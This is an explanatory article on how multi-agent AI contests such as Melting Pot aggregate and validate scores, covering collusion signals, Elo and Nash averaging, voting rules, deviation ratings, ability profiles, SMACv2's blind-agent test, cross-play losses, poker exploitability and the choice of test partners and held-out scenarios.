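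Behaviour alone can also arouse false suspicion. In a league of the 2005 Prisoner's Dilemma contest that allowed one entry per team, Slany and Kienreich noticed that two low-ranked programs kept cooperating with the winner while it defected against them. They suspected a disguised team, but the same programs gave Slany and Kienreich's own entry the same advantage, and they later decided that the pattern was most likely a coincidence. The year before, Slany and Kienreich had themselves submitted a colluding program under the name of an invented Romanian student, and the disguise went unnoticed.

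Melting Pot's organisers have an easier task because they know which agents belong to the same entry. They only have to measure how those agents treat strangers who behave well, not prove that the agents are working together. An entrant could still pass by cooperating with any bot that resembles the organisers' usual test bots and exploiting everyone else. To make that harder, the organisers could use other entrants' agents as partners, since each team knows only the signal its own agents use to recognise each other. But rival teams could agree on a common signal before the contest so that their agents treat each other as teammates.

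## Averaging over games, and what the average conceals

After deciding which rewards to count, organisers have to combine the results from different games into one ranking. The 2023 Melting Pot contest ranked entries by their mean normalised score across its four games, so an entry can win mainly because of its score in one game.

### How one game can decide a ranking

In this invented case, a specialist has the higher mean although it loses three of the four games:

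| Entry | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Mean | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| All-rounder | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.25 |

If the organisers ranked the two entries within each game and averaged their places, the all-rounder would win.

The specialist's 3.0 may also be less impressive than it looks. On the contest's scale, the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 1, but an entry can score above 1. If the baselines earn between 20 and 30 points in one game, an entry that earns 50 scores 3.0. If they earn between 20 and 120 in another, an entry that beats the best of them by the same 20 points scores only 1.2. Although the games have equal weight, an extra point of reward raises the average most in games where the baselines happened to perform alike.

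The contest's top two teams also had very uneven results, which Trivedi and colleagues think were probably due to overfitting to certain games. But for the runners-up, the mix-up of colour codes is enough to explain the failure in Allelopathic Harvest. The organisers modelled the abilities of eight entries. The one with the best overall score had the lowest estimated ability in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while an entry from a generally weak team had the highest in Allelopathic Harvest.

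The organisers' outlier check probably could not reveal this problem, because they discarded the best and worst quarter of the episodes, not of the games. If the trimming takes place within each game, an entry that scores about 3.0 in every episode of one game keeps that score. Dropping each entry's best and worst game would leave the specialist with a score of 0.5 and the all-rounder with 1.05.

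Ranking by game has its own weakness, because an entry's place depends on who else takes part. Suppose three more teams enter slightly weaker copies of the specialist. In game 1, the copies push the all-rounder down to fifth, so its average place worsens to 2.0. The specialist still averages 1.75 and now wins, although neither entry has changed.

The contest counted only one entry per team, so a team could not do this alone. But different teams are likely to submit similar entries, since most submissions started from the same baseline code. Ranking by game also would not penalise an entry that recognises its own agents and exploits outsiders in all four games.

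### How duplicates shift averages and Elo ratings

Scenarios can duplicate each other too. Within a game, every scenario had equal weight, however similar some of them were. In Clean Up, for example, five of the nine public scenarios used bots that clean when enough others do.

Suppose entry C does well with these reciprocating bots and entry D does better with the rest:

| Entry | Each of the 5 reciprocator scenarios | Each of the 4 others | Mean of all 9 | Mean if the 5 count as one |
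|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.04 | 0.76 |
| D | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

C wins only because the designers made five versions of the same kind of bot.

Duplicate opponents have a similar effect on Elo, a rating system devised for chess and since applied to AI systems. Elo gives each player *i* a rating $r_i$ and predicts that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

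After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that adding copies of one agent can inflate the rating of another agent that beats it.

In an example that works like rock-paper-scissors, three agents beat each other in a circle, each winning about 99 per cent of its games against the agent it beats. With one agent of each type, all three have the same Elo rating. Adding a second paper agent gives scissors two opponents it can beat and rock two that beat it. If every pair plays equally often, scissors settles about 180 points above rock. Elo therefore predicts that scissors will win 74 per cent of its games against rock, but it wins only about 1 per cent.

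Copies don't distort the ratings if the results fit Elo's formula exactly, because the extra games then agree with the existing ratings. But real programs can beat each other in a circle. Balduzzi and colleagues examined Go results in which one version of AlphaGo beat another in 70 per cent of games, the losing version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the winning version in 60 per cent of games.

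People can also use duplicates to manipulate a ranking. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that anyone can submit any prompt to Chatbot Arena any number of times. Someone could raise a model's rating by submitting many similar prompts that the model is known to handle well.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a method called Nash averaging, which derives the weights from the results. For a table with one row per entry and one column per scenario, it works as follows:

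1. Treat the table as a game between two imaginary players. One picks an entry and wants a high score, while the other picks a scenario and wants a low one. Both may spread their choice over several options.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices at which neither player can do better by changing its own.
3. If there are several equilibria, take the one that spreads the weight most evenly.
4. Rate each entry by its average score under the scenario-picker's weights.

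In the Clean Up example, the scenario-picker puts a total weight of 0.4 on the reciprocator scenarios and 0.6 on the others. C scores 0.4 × 1.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.92, and D scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.92. These scores are the same with one reciprocator scenario or fifty exact copies of it, because the copies share the 0.4. Copies of an entry do not affect the ratings either. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that organisers can include every task and agent they have, since duplicates and easy tasks will not bias the result.

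The tie between C and D is typical. In equilibrium, all the entries that the entry-picker uses must earn the same score, because it would drop any that scored lower. Balduzzi and colleagues re-evaluated 20 agents on 54 Atari games and found that human players tied for first with the best programs. They suggest that AI systems had looked better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited AI. Their software looked for any equilibrium, not the most even one, so the exact weights may partly depend on which one it found.

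Nash averaging can also let one very hard scenario determine the ratings. Suppose the designers add a Clean Up scenario in which the bots are so strong that C and D both score 0.1. The scenario-picker puts all its weight there, both entries get a rating of 0.1, and the other nine scenarios no longer count. Balduzzi and colleagues call the method "a harsh master" and warn that it takes control away from the user and that its weights are only as good as the agents and tasks in the data.

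The guarantee about duplicates covers only exact copies, but a contest mostly has near-copies, such as bots that retaliate after two defections and others that retaliate after three. Small differences between scenarios usually change the top score only a little, but they can shift the weights abruptly. In a three-agent example from Balduzzi and colleagues, a tiny change in the results drops an agent from a tie for first place to well behind the others. A contest with noisy scores would have to check for such jumps before awarding a prize.

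### Treating each game as a voter

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticises Nash averaging because it may assess agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. Organisers also cannot give an important task more weight by repeating it. The alternative, Voting-as-Evaluation, draws on election theory. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes its use with 57 Atari games, where each game acts as a voter and ranks the agents by their average score.

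A ballot contains only an order, so the organisers need not put rewards from different games on a common scale. The specialist's 3.0 in game 1 counts as one vote, just as a score of 1.06 would. But as Marris and colleagues note, ballots discard the size of each difference. A lead of 0.01 that might be due to luck counts as much as a lead of 2.0.

The winner can depend on which voting rule the organisers use to combine the games. Averaging the places is one such rule, and adding copies of the specialist changed the winner under it. If the organisers instead compare the entries two at a time, the all-rounder beats the specialist by three games to one, however many copies take part.

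However, pairwise majorities can form a cycle. Suppose three games rank three entries as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. X beats Y in two games, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two, so no entry beats all the others. A rule called *maximal lotteries* handles this by giving each entry a probability of winning, here one third. Marris and colleagues list it among the methods that cannot be distorted by adding copies of an entry.

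Voting does not protect against duplicate scenarios, because each copy adds another vote. If each of the nine Clean Up scenarios gets one vote, C beats D by five votes to four. If the five reciprocator scenarios share one vote, D wins by four to one. Organisers who use voting still have to decide which scenarios are too similar to count separately. They can also give extra votes to the scenarios they care about most.

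### Ratings for games with more than two sides

The guarantees of Nash averaging hold only for games between two players with opposite interests. Melting Pot has up to sixteen players, who can often gain together. Marris and colleagues developed *deviation ratings* to ignore duplicates in games with any number of players and any mixture of interests.

Their method uses a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of choices at random, one for each player, from a distribution that everyone knows. The distribution σ is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by ignoring the mediator and always making one fixed choice. The rating of a choice *a′* is the amount a player would gain by switching to it:

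$$r(a') = \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,\big[\,G(a', a_{\text{others}}) - G(a)\,\big].$$

Here *G(a)* is the player's payoff when everyone follows the combination *a*, and the other term is its payoff when it plays *a′* while the others still follow the mediator. At equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so the best possible rating is zero. There are usually many such equilibria, so the algorithm looks for one that minimizes the largest possible gain from switching. It then fixes the ratings that determine this limit and repeats the process for the remaining choices.

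Marris and colleagues prove that every game has exactly one set of deviation ratings and that adding copies of a choice never changes them. Adding a blend of existing choices does not change the original ratings either. This covers some near-duplicates, such as an agent that plays like one existing agent half the time and like another the rest of the time.

With standard software, the calculation time grows moderately with the size of the payoff table. But the table needs an entry for every combination of choices. With 20 agents to choose from, three places give 8,000 combinations, and the seven places in Clean Up give 1.28 billion.

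Marris and colleagues applied the method to results from Livebench, a benchmark that tests language models on 18 tasks. In their game, two players each pick a model and a third picks a task. The third player earns the gap between the two models, so it has no reason to pick a task that every model fails. Elo and plain averaging gave nearly identical ratings. In the deviation ratings, four models from 2024 shared first place, each with its own strengths, such as generating code for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and summarising for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

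A shared first place fairly describes models with different strengths, and it discourages readers from treating small differences in the average as meaningful. It is less useful to organisers with a single first prize, who would have to break the tie by deciding which tasks matter most. Organisers who use the plain average also make that decision, but without discussing it.

Ratings also influence what developers work on. Marris and colleagues simulated this by starting with eight random strategies per player and repeatedly replacing the worst-rated quarter with new random ones. They then measured how close the surviving strategies came to an equilibrium of the full game. Selecting by deviation ratings brought the strategies closer both in a game where the players had opposite interests and in one where their interests were mixed, while selecting by plain averages did so only in the first.

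The test covered just two games, and neither method raised the players' average payoffs. Marris and colleagues also cite Liu and others (2025) as evidence that developers who optimise for game-theoretic ratings make more holistic improvements.

### A profile of abilities instead of one score

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 26 entries from the Melting Pot final to find out what a high average consists of. They estimated which cooperative abilities each entry had, using the organisers' 16 yes-or-no tags, which described what each of the 51 held-out scenarios demanded of the agents.

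They first removed three duplicate tags. "Partner choice" and "ostracism" applied to the same scenarios as "time pressure", and "sanctioning" applied to the same ones as "teaching". Of the remaining 13, they kept only those associated with lower scores, because a real demand on agents should make a scenario harder. This left seven: prosocial newcomers, visitor, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

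Their model gives each entry an ability $\theta_j$ between 0 and 1 for each tag *j*, and a "base chance" *ρ* that applies when a tag is absent. If *k* of the seven tags are present, the predicted score on a scale from 0 to 1 is

$$\Lambda = \rho^{\,7-k} \prod_{j\ \text{present}} \theta_j.$$

The formula multiplies one factor for each tag, which is the ability if the tag is present and the base chance *ρ* if it is absent, so strength in one ability does not make up for a lack of another. Tešić and colleagues describe *ρ* as the chance of success when no demand is present, but for a scenario without any tags the formula gives $\rho^7$, a predicted score of 0.32 when *ρ* is 0.85.

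Tešić and colleagues averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes and fitted the model to each entry separately. The model predicted some entries' scores poorly, so they interpreted only the profiles with an R² above 0.25, meaning the model accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in the entry's scores.

The higher-scoring entries also had higher base chances, which Tešić and colleagues take to mean that these entries did well in scenarios that made no prosocial demand. Some lower-scoring entries had greater abilities in reciprocity, convention following and dealing with newcomers. Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability. They found high base chances among learned entries as well, so their suspicion covers those entries as well as the hand-written winner.

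Two invented entries show how the choice of scenarios could produce such a result. Entry E has a base chance of 0.85 and a reciprocity ability of 0.4, while the values for Entry F are 0.82 and 0.8, respectively. Each scenario has either no tags or only the reciprocity tag.

| Scenarios | Predicted score of E | Predicted score of F |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | 0.85⁷ = 0.32 | 0.82⁷ = 0.25 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.85⁶ × 0.4 = 0.15 | 0.82⁶ × 0.8 = 0.24 |
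| Average if 20 per cent call for reciprocity | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Average if 70 per cent call for reciprocity | 0.20 | 0.24 |

E wins if fewer than about 44 per cent of the scenarios call for reciprocity, and F wins if more do. The organisers therefore determine which of the two wins when they choose the mix of scenarios, even though they have not seen either entry.

### How far the profiles support the suspicion

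A high base chance, *ρ*, is weak evidence that an entry avoided cooperation. Most tags apply to few scenarios, so the base chance enters nearly every prediction several times. An entry that plays better everywhere will therefore probably get a higher *ρ*, even if it doesn't avoid cooperation. The change in an entry's predicted score when a tag is present is more informative, and it depends on the ratio of the entry's ability to its base chance.

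Tešić and colleagues publish estimates for all the entries. The table below uses these estimates to compare the entry that Trivedi and colleagues identify as the best overall with one from another team, labelled team 4.

| Tag | Change in the best entry's predicted score | Change in the team 4 entry's predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | −50% | +3% |
| Convention following | −32% | −13% |
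| Visitor | +16% | −36% |

The figures for reciprocity and convention following fit the suspicion about the winner, but the figure for visitor scenarios does not, because the winner's predicted score rises when its agents are the minority among strangers. Its low reciprocity may also reflect the game more than the demand for reciprocity. The model does not account for which of the four games was played, and in the public set the reciprocating bots appeared only in Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the held-out set was similar, an entry that was just bad at the Prisoner's Dilemma would look poor at reciprocity.

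The selection of tags makes the main finding partly circular. Tešić and colleagues kept a tag only if the 18 better entries scored lower in scenarios that had it, so these entries were bound to do better, on the whole, where each remaining tag was absent. A scenario with none of the seven remaining tags may also have one of the six they dropped for not lowering scores, and it may well require a kind of cooperation that the leading entries were good at.

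Some tags cover only a few scenarios, which limits what the profiles can show. The best entry's teaching ability, for instance, could plausibly lie between 0.61 and 0.93, and Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that sparse tags make it hard to tell entries apart. Even the narrower ranges may understate the uncertainty, because all 16 data points that each of the better entries has per scenario come from play with the same group of bots.

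The test of the model's predictions has a related weakness. Tešić and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data points, and the numbers show that they split at least some scenarios between the two parts. The test therefore partly measures how well the model predicts further episodes of scenarios it was fitted to. Setting aside whole scenarios would better test whether the profiles carry over to new scenarios.

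Because the code and data are public, other researchers could make that change and add the four games to the model. They could also compare the leaders with the other entries in tagged and untagged scenarios of the same game, using all 13 distinct tags. If the leaders' advantage shrank or disappeared wherever a scenario called for cooperation, the suspicion would be much better supported. For future contests, Tešić and colleagues recommend tags that do not duplicate each other and each apply to more scenarios.

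## Memorised partners and starting positions, and how to vary them

Organisers cannot learn how agents handle situations missing from their scenarios, even with a better average or a profile of abilities. If every game starts the same way, or every partner has much the same habits, an agent can memorise that one case and still score well. Experiments with a war game, laser tag and poker indicate how much a test with too little variation can miss.

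### Winning battles without looking

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was for years one of the most popular benchmarks for cooperative learning agents. It consists of 14 small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the team must defeat an army run by the game's built-in AI. The unit types and starting positions on each map never change. By 2022, the best algorithms won nearly every game on most maps.

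In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether the agents needed to see the battle at all by training some that received only their own identity number and the current time step number. Such an agent can't notice an approaching enemy or a dead teammate, so it can only learn which actions tend to work at each time step. This is no handicap if a game always begins the same way and involves no chance, because a fixed list of moves for each agent can then be as good as any other plan.

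The blind agents did worse overall than sighted agents, but they still won often on many maps. Ellis and colleagues used two standard learning algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. On several maps, blind agents trained with MAPPO did as well as sighted ones. In a battle of 27 units against 30, sighted agents did much better, but the blind ones still had a high win rate. There were only four maps where neither algorithm produced a good blind team. One of these was Corridor, where six units have to block a narrow passage against 24 attackers.

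On maps where a blind team wins just as often, a high win rate is not evidence that published SMAC agents use what they see, though these results do not show that the agents ignore it.

Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict the future-reward estimates of agents with normal vision from the time step alone. For most of a game, the error was 5 to 10 per cent of the average estimate. They conclude that the agents' observations hardly influence the estimates. This is weaker evidence than the blind agents' wins, because future reward would also be predictable for a team that nearly always won by reacting skilfully.

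Their new benchmark, SMACv2, randomises the units' types and starting positions before each game. On some maps the enemy's positions mirror the team's, and on others the team starts in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. Each unit type has its own sight and attack ranges, so the best tactics depend on which types are drawn. When the armies are equal in number, both get the same mix of types, so that a lucky draw doesn't decide the battle.

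A blind agent could not learn to play well on any of the new SMACv2 maps, even those where ordinary agents often won. But SMACv2 randomises only the armies and their positions. The enemy is still the same built-in AI, and the teammates still train together, so agents can adapt to the behaviour of one opponent and of each other.

### Partners from another training run

In an earlier experiment, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues studied how much agents come to depend on their training partners (*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). They trained several pairs of agents on the same game with the same algorithm, changing only the random numbers at the start of training, and then swapped partners between the pairs.

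They recorded the results in a *joint-policy correlation* matrix. The row shows which training run supplied the first player, the column shows which run supplied the second, and each cell contains the pair's average total reward over 100 games. Pairs that trained together are on the diagonal. If $\bar{D}$ is the average of the diagonal cells and $\bar{O}$ the average of the others, the *average proportional loss* is

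$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}.$$

| Game | Reward with training partner | Reward with partner from another run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smaller map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, larger map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Collecting apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

In laser tag, a player earns a point by hitting the other player twice with a beam, which sends that player back to a starting point. The players see only part of the map, and the loss was greater on larger maps, where more was out of sight. The other two games showed hardly any loss, presumably because the players do not need to coordinate.

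The change of partner was about as mild as possible, because the new partners had learned the same game by the same method. Even so, agents on the larger map lost most of their reward. Such a weakness would be less visible in Melting Pot's resident scenarios, where most of an agent's partners come from its own entry, than in its visitor scenarios.

Lanctot and colleagues reduced the loss by training agents in a hierarchy, where each level learns to play against a mixture of agents from its own level and those below. With ten levels, the loss on the larger map fell to 15.0 per cent. Agents earned slightly less with their training partners (18.72 instead of 20.15) but far more with partners they had not trained with (15.90 instead of 5.71). With five levels, the loss was only slightly higher, at 15.6 per cent.

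In a contest, this measure would miss overfitting in hand-written entries. A hand-written program has no separate training runs, and its copies cooperate perfectly even if they rely on a secret greeting, so its loss is zero. The organisers would have to test it with partners from other sources. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) separates *cross-play* from *inter-algorithm cross-play*, in which a different algorithm trained the partners.

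### Poker programs and their worst opponent

Every hand of poker begins with a new random deal, so a program can't memorise starting positions. The weak point of poker contests was the choice of opponents. The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked programs by their results against each other. In the 2016 contest in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the margins in matches among the top three were tiny, at most 0.024 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet), according to *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016).

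Lisý and Bowling wanted to know each program's *exploitability*, which is how much it loses on average to the opponent best suited to beating it. If the players take turns in the two seats and $u(\sigma', \sigma)$ is the average win of strategy σ′ against strategy σ, then

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\sigma'} u(\sigma', \sigma).$$

The game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to compute this maximum. However, any opponent that beats a program provides a lower bound, because the best opponent must win at least as much. Lisý and Bowling built a simple one, called *local best response*, that works as follows:

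1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each move by the program, it checks how likely the program was to make that move with each possible pair and updates the probabilities.
3. It estimates what each of its own options would win, assuming that nobody bets again unless the program folds at once.
4. It takes the best option, or folds if none has a positive value.

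For example, if the pot holds 100 chips, calling costs 50 and the chance of winning is 40 per cent, then calling is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10 chips. Folding is worth nothing, so the exploiter calls.

Slumbot, which came second in the contest, lost about 4.0 big blinds per hand to a version of this exploiter. Act1, which came third, lost about 3.3. A program that folded every hand would lose only 0.75. Slumbot was easier to exploit than Act1 even though it had beaten Act1 in the contest.

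The rival programs failed to exploit these weaknesses partly because they shared them. The top three all reduced the game to a manageable size by grouping similar hands and treating each group as a single hand. Lisý and Bowling attribute much of the exploitability to this grouping. Their exploiter used the exact cards, so it could profit from differences between hands that the programs grouped together.

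These losses are the worst case, because the exploiter knew how the program would play every possible hand, which no ordinary opponent knows. A good result against the exploiter doesn't prove that a program is safe. One program that did not group its cards beat a restricted version of the exploiter by about 0.5 big blinds per hand, although a true best response with the same betting options would have beaten that program by 0.09.

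A worst-case test can also reward the wrong behaviour when the aim is cooperation. In the Stag Hunt from the opening section, an agent paired with a partner who always hunts hare scores 0 if it hunts stag and 2 if it hunts hare. A ranking by worst result would therefore favour an agent that never tries to cooperate.

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) defines a measure that avoids this problem. An agent's *regret* in a scenario is the best possible focal return minus the return the agent gets. An agent that always hunts hare has a regret of 2 with a partner who hunts stag, because it could have earned 4, and one that always hunts stag has the same regret with a partner who hunts hare. An agent that correctly predicts its partner's choice has no regret with either partner.

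### Why many scenarios can still be too similar

You can't tell from the number of scenarios which features vary between them. The poker contest involved a great many different hands, but it varied the type of opponent much less than the cards. SMACv2 creates a new battle for every game, but it varies only the armies and not the AI that commands the enemy.

A formula from survey statistics shows how little is gained by adding more scenarios of one kind. Suppose the organisers want to know an entry's average over a wide range of situations, but all their scenarios belong to one family. If the entry happens to suit that family, it will score above its wider average in most of them. If these deviations have correlation ρ between any two scenarios, then *n* scenarios are worth only

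$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 51 scenarios are worth 8.5 independent ones and 500 are worth 9.8. However many the organisers add, the total never exceeds ten. With ρ = 0.5 it never exceeds two. Nobody has published an estimate of ρ for Melting Pot, but unless it is very small, a few scenarios from a different family would add more information than hundreds from the same one.

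For a similar reason, Ellis and colleagues recommend testing on several benchmarks. Researchers commonly use just one and rely on its scenarios for variety, but a flaw in the underlying game, such as a predictable start, can affect most of those scenarios.

### Choosing partners by the responses they require

Choosing partners that behave differently may not make a test more varied, because the best response to each of them can be the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent scores most by defecting both against a player who always cooperates (5 instead of 3) and against one who always defects (1 instead of 0). If these are the only partners, a test can't distinguish an agent that adapts from one that defects against everybody.

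Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, therefore choose partners by how much the best responses to them differ. They study *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without any practice together. Their main test is Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup for a shared reward. The method has six steps:

1. The designers list events that can occur in the game, such as putting an onion in a pot. A program then draws random weights for a few of these events and adds the weighted events to the game's normal reward. Keeping the normal reward discourages partners from sabotaging the work.
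2. For each set of weights, a partner trains on the altered reward alongside a teammate that receives only the normal one. The teammate serves as an approximate best response to that partner.
3. The program counts how often each event occurs when the best response plays with its partner, which gives a list of numbers $\theta_i$. It compares every two best responses by $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$, the sum of the products of their matching counts.
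4. It draws many subsets of partners and keeps the one for which the table *K* has the largest determinant.
5. It adds earlier versions of the chosen partners, taken from partway through their training, so that the test includes less skilled players.
6. It divides an entry's reward with each partner by the reward of the best response to that partner, and averages the middle half of these ratios.

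The determinant measures how different the best responses are. For two responses with the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), it is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. It is 0 whenever two lists are identical, so designers can't raise this measure by adding duplicates.

The ratio in the last step puts partners of different skill on the same scale. An entry that earns 60 where the best response earns 80 gets 0.75, and so does one that earns 30 where the best response earns 40. But because only the middle half of the results is averaged, an entry can fail completely with a fifth of its partners and keep the same average. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of results as well.

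They checked the method by comparing its rankings of five training algorithms with rankings based on games with people. These are the results for one kitchen layout, Counter Circuit:

| Algorithm | Rank with people | Rank with ZSC-Eval's partners | Rank with ordinary trained partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| FCP | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MEP | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 |

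The ordinary partners had learned by self-play (playing with copies of themselves). An organiser who used them to score entrants would have put the algorithm that came fourth with human partners in first place.

In the second layout, ZSC-Eval's ranking matched the human ranking except that two adjacent algorithms were swapped. This is weak evidence, because self-play came last under every method, which leaves only four algorithms to compare. A random ordering of four would match the human ranking at least that closely one time in six. HSP may also have an advantage in this test, because it builds its training partners in much the same way as ZSC-Eval builds its test partners. In the second layout, HSP placed one position higher in ZSC-Eval's ranking than in the human ranking.

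Even well-chosen partners are of little use if the game allows only one sensible way to cooperate. In two popular Overcooked layouts, Wang and colleagues found little difference between the algorithms, and even self-play did well. The differences grew when they added versions of old layouts with several recipes and new layouts in which the cooks had to share more of the work. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists as a requirement for such a test that more than one convention be workable.

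*JaxAHT* (2026), a library of test games, includes a further check on whether test partners require different skills. Its developers trained a best response to most of the partners and then paired each response with all the other partners. If each response does well mainly with its own partner, the partners probably do require different skills. But the same pattern was a sign of overfitting in Lanctot and colleagues' experiment, and it can be here too, since a best response may fail with another partner just because it can't cope with small changes. *JaxAHT* therefore also compares how the pairs play, to see whether they really behave differently.

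*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) also selects its test partners from a larger pool, keeping 12 of 24 candidates in one game and 12 of 60 for each layout in another. Each partner plays in both starting positions, so the test exposes an agent that has learned only one of the two roles.

### Rivals, people and partners that change

Other teams' entries can expose private signals, and they can also serve as partners that have no reason to behave like the organisers' bots. But the poker result suggests that rivals may have the same blind spots, especially if they started from the same baseline code. Wang and colleagues say such comparisons can also be unfair, because some entries may have trained with partners very similar to those in the test. Removing each entry's familiar partners would mean testing entries with different sets of partners.

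Organisers can therefore combine partners from several sources and report the results for each source separately. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) did this with agents that are supposed to adapt during play. The agents performed moderately better with new teammates trained by reinforcement learning than with hand-written ones from a different family, but they adapted little to either. In the earlier carry-over model, this kind of comparison shows how quickly *k* falls as partners become less familiar.

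Partners can also change during a game, as in one experiment in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), where the partner switches to a different way of playing halfway through. The test partners in *ConventionPlay* (2026) adapt to others, but each has learned to respond to only some of the possible conventions, so the agent must find out which ones its partner can follow. Group size can vary too. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends Overcooked to larger groups and tests teams of agents alongside strangers in games of two, three and five players.

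Human partners are the most realistic test if the agents are meant to work with people, but they are expensive. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) collected data from 119 participants, each of whom played three four-minute rounds for $7 plus a bonus of up to $3. The total was between $833 and $1,190 for at most 357 games, whereas each entry in the Melting Pot final played 4,080 games.

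Generating new scenarios also stops entrants from memorising them, and takes fewer resources. The organisers could publish the program that generates the scenarios and the range of every setting, then draw the final scenarios after the deadline. If every practice submission also faced newly drawn bots, entrants could not use their scores to adapt to a fixed hidden set. They could still adapt to the generator, so the test would cover only the range of bots that the generator can produce.

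Entrants could prepare for such a test by training with a wider range of partners, which is what the organisers would want. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *RPM*, store earlier versions of their agents, sorted by score, and reuse them as training partners. They report that this raised performance on Melting Pot by up to 402 per cent on average. But according to Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, more variety in training often fails to make agents reliable with unseen partners.

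### Matching the held-out set to the claim

How different the hidden scenarios should be depends on what the organisers want to conclude from the scores. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, propose that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out material should differ from what its developers worked with. They distinguish four levels of generality and sort 17 benchmarks for language-model agents into them. The third column below applies their scheme to Melting Pot.

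| Intended generality | What to hold out | Equivalent in Melting Pot | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution | New samples from the same distribution | New bots made by the same method | 1 of 1 |
| One task | Samples from a different distribution | Bots made by other methods or other people | 3 of 6 |
| One domain | Whole tasks | Substrates that entrants have not seen | 1 of 8 |
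| Fully general | Whole domains | A different kind of multi-agent test | 0 of 2 |

Kapoor and colleagues found that only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, even counting those whose developers had only planned one. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess a benchmark's intended level because its developers had not stated it.

The 2023 Melting Pot contest held out only what the first row requires, although its organisers' broad aims call for at least the second. Holding out what the third row requires would have made it a different contest, in which the winning team's game-specific rules would have been of little use. The later Concordia contest also used held-out scenarios, but its agents were built on language models.

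Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar case in WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. The leading agent in 2024, STeP, completed 35.8 per cent of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next best. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. To find a user's profile, for instance, the agent added "/user/" and the name to the site's address. This fails if the site changes the format of its addresses, which WebArena did not test.

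STeP's developers set out to solve a known list of tasks, so this design was reasonable for their purpose. The score is misleading only to readers who take it as a measure of how well an agent can use the web. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark developers responsible for preventing such shortcuts, since designing one test well is much easier than inspecting every agent.

### What variation costs

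More varied scenarios make an entry's average score less precise. Suppose the organisers draw *n* scenarios independently from a wide range and play *e* episodes of each. If τ is the standard deviation of the entry's true scores between scenarios, and σ that of single episodes within a scenario, then

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,e}}.$$

The table uses invented values of τ, with σ = 0.6 as in the earlier example:

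| Spread between scenarios (τ) | Scenarios | Episodes of each | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 80 | 4,080 | 0.030 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 80 | 4,080 | 0.085 |
| 0.6 | 1,020 | 4 | 4,080 | 0.021 |

Tripling the spread makes the error almost three times as large, and playing more episodes of the same 51 scenarios would barely reduce it. Playing the same total number of episodes over 1,020 scenarios cuts the error to a quarter of its size. Part of the error also cancels out when two entries are compared on the same scenarios, because a hard scenario lowers both scores.

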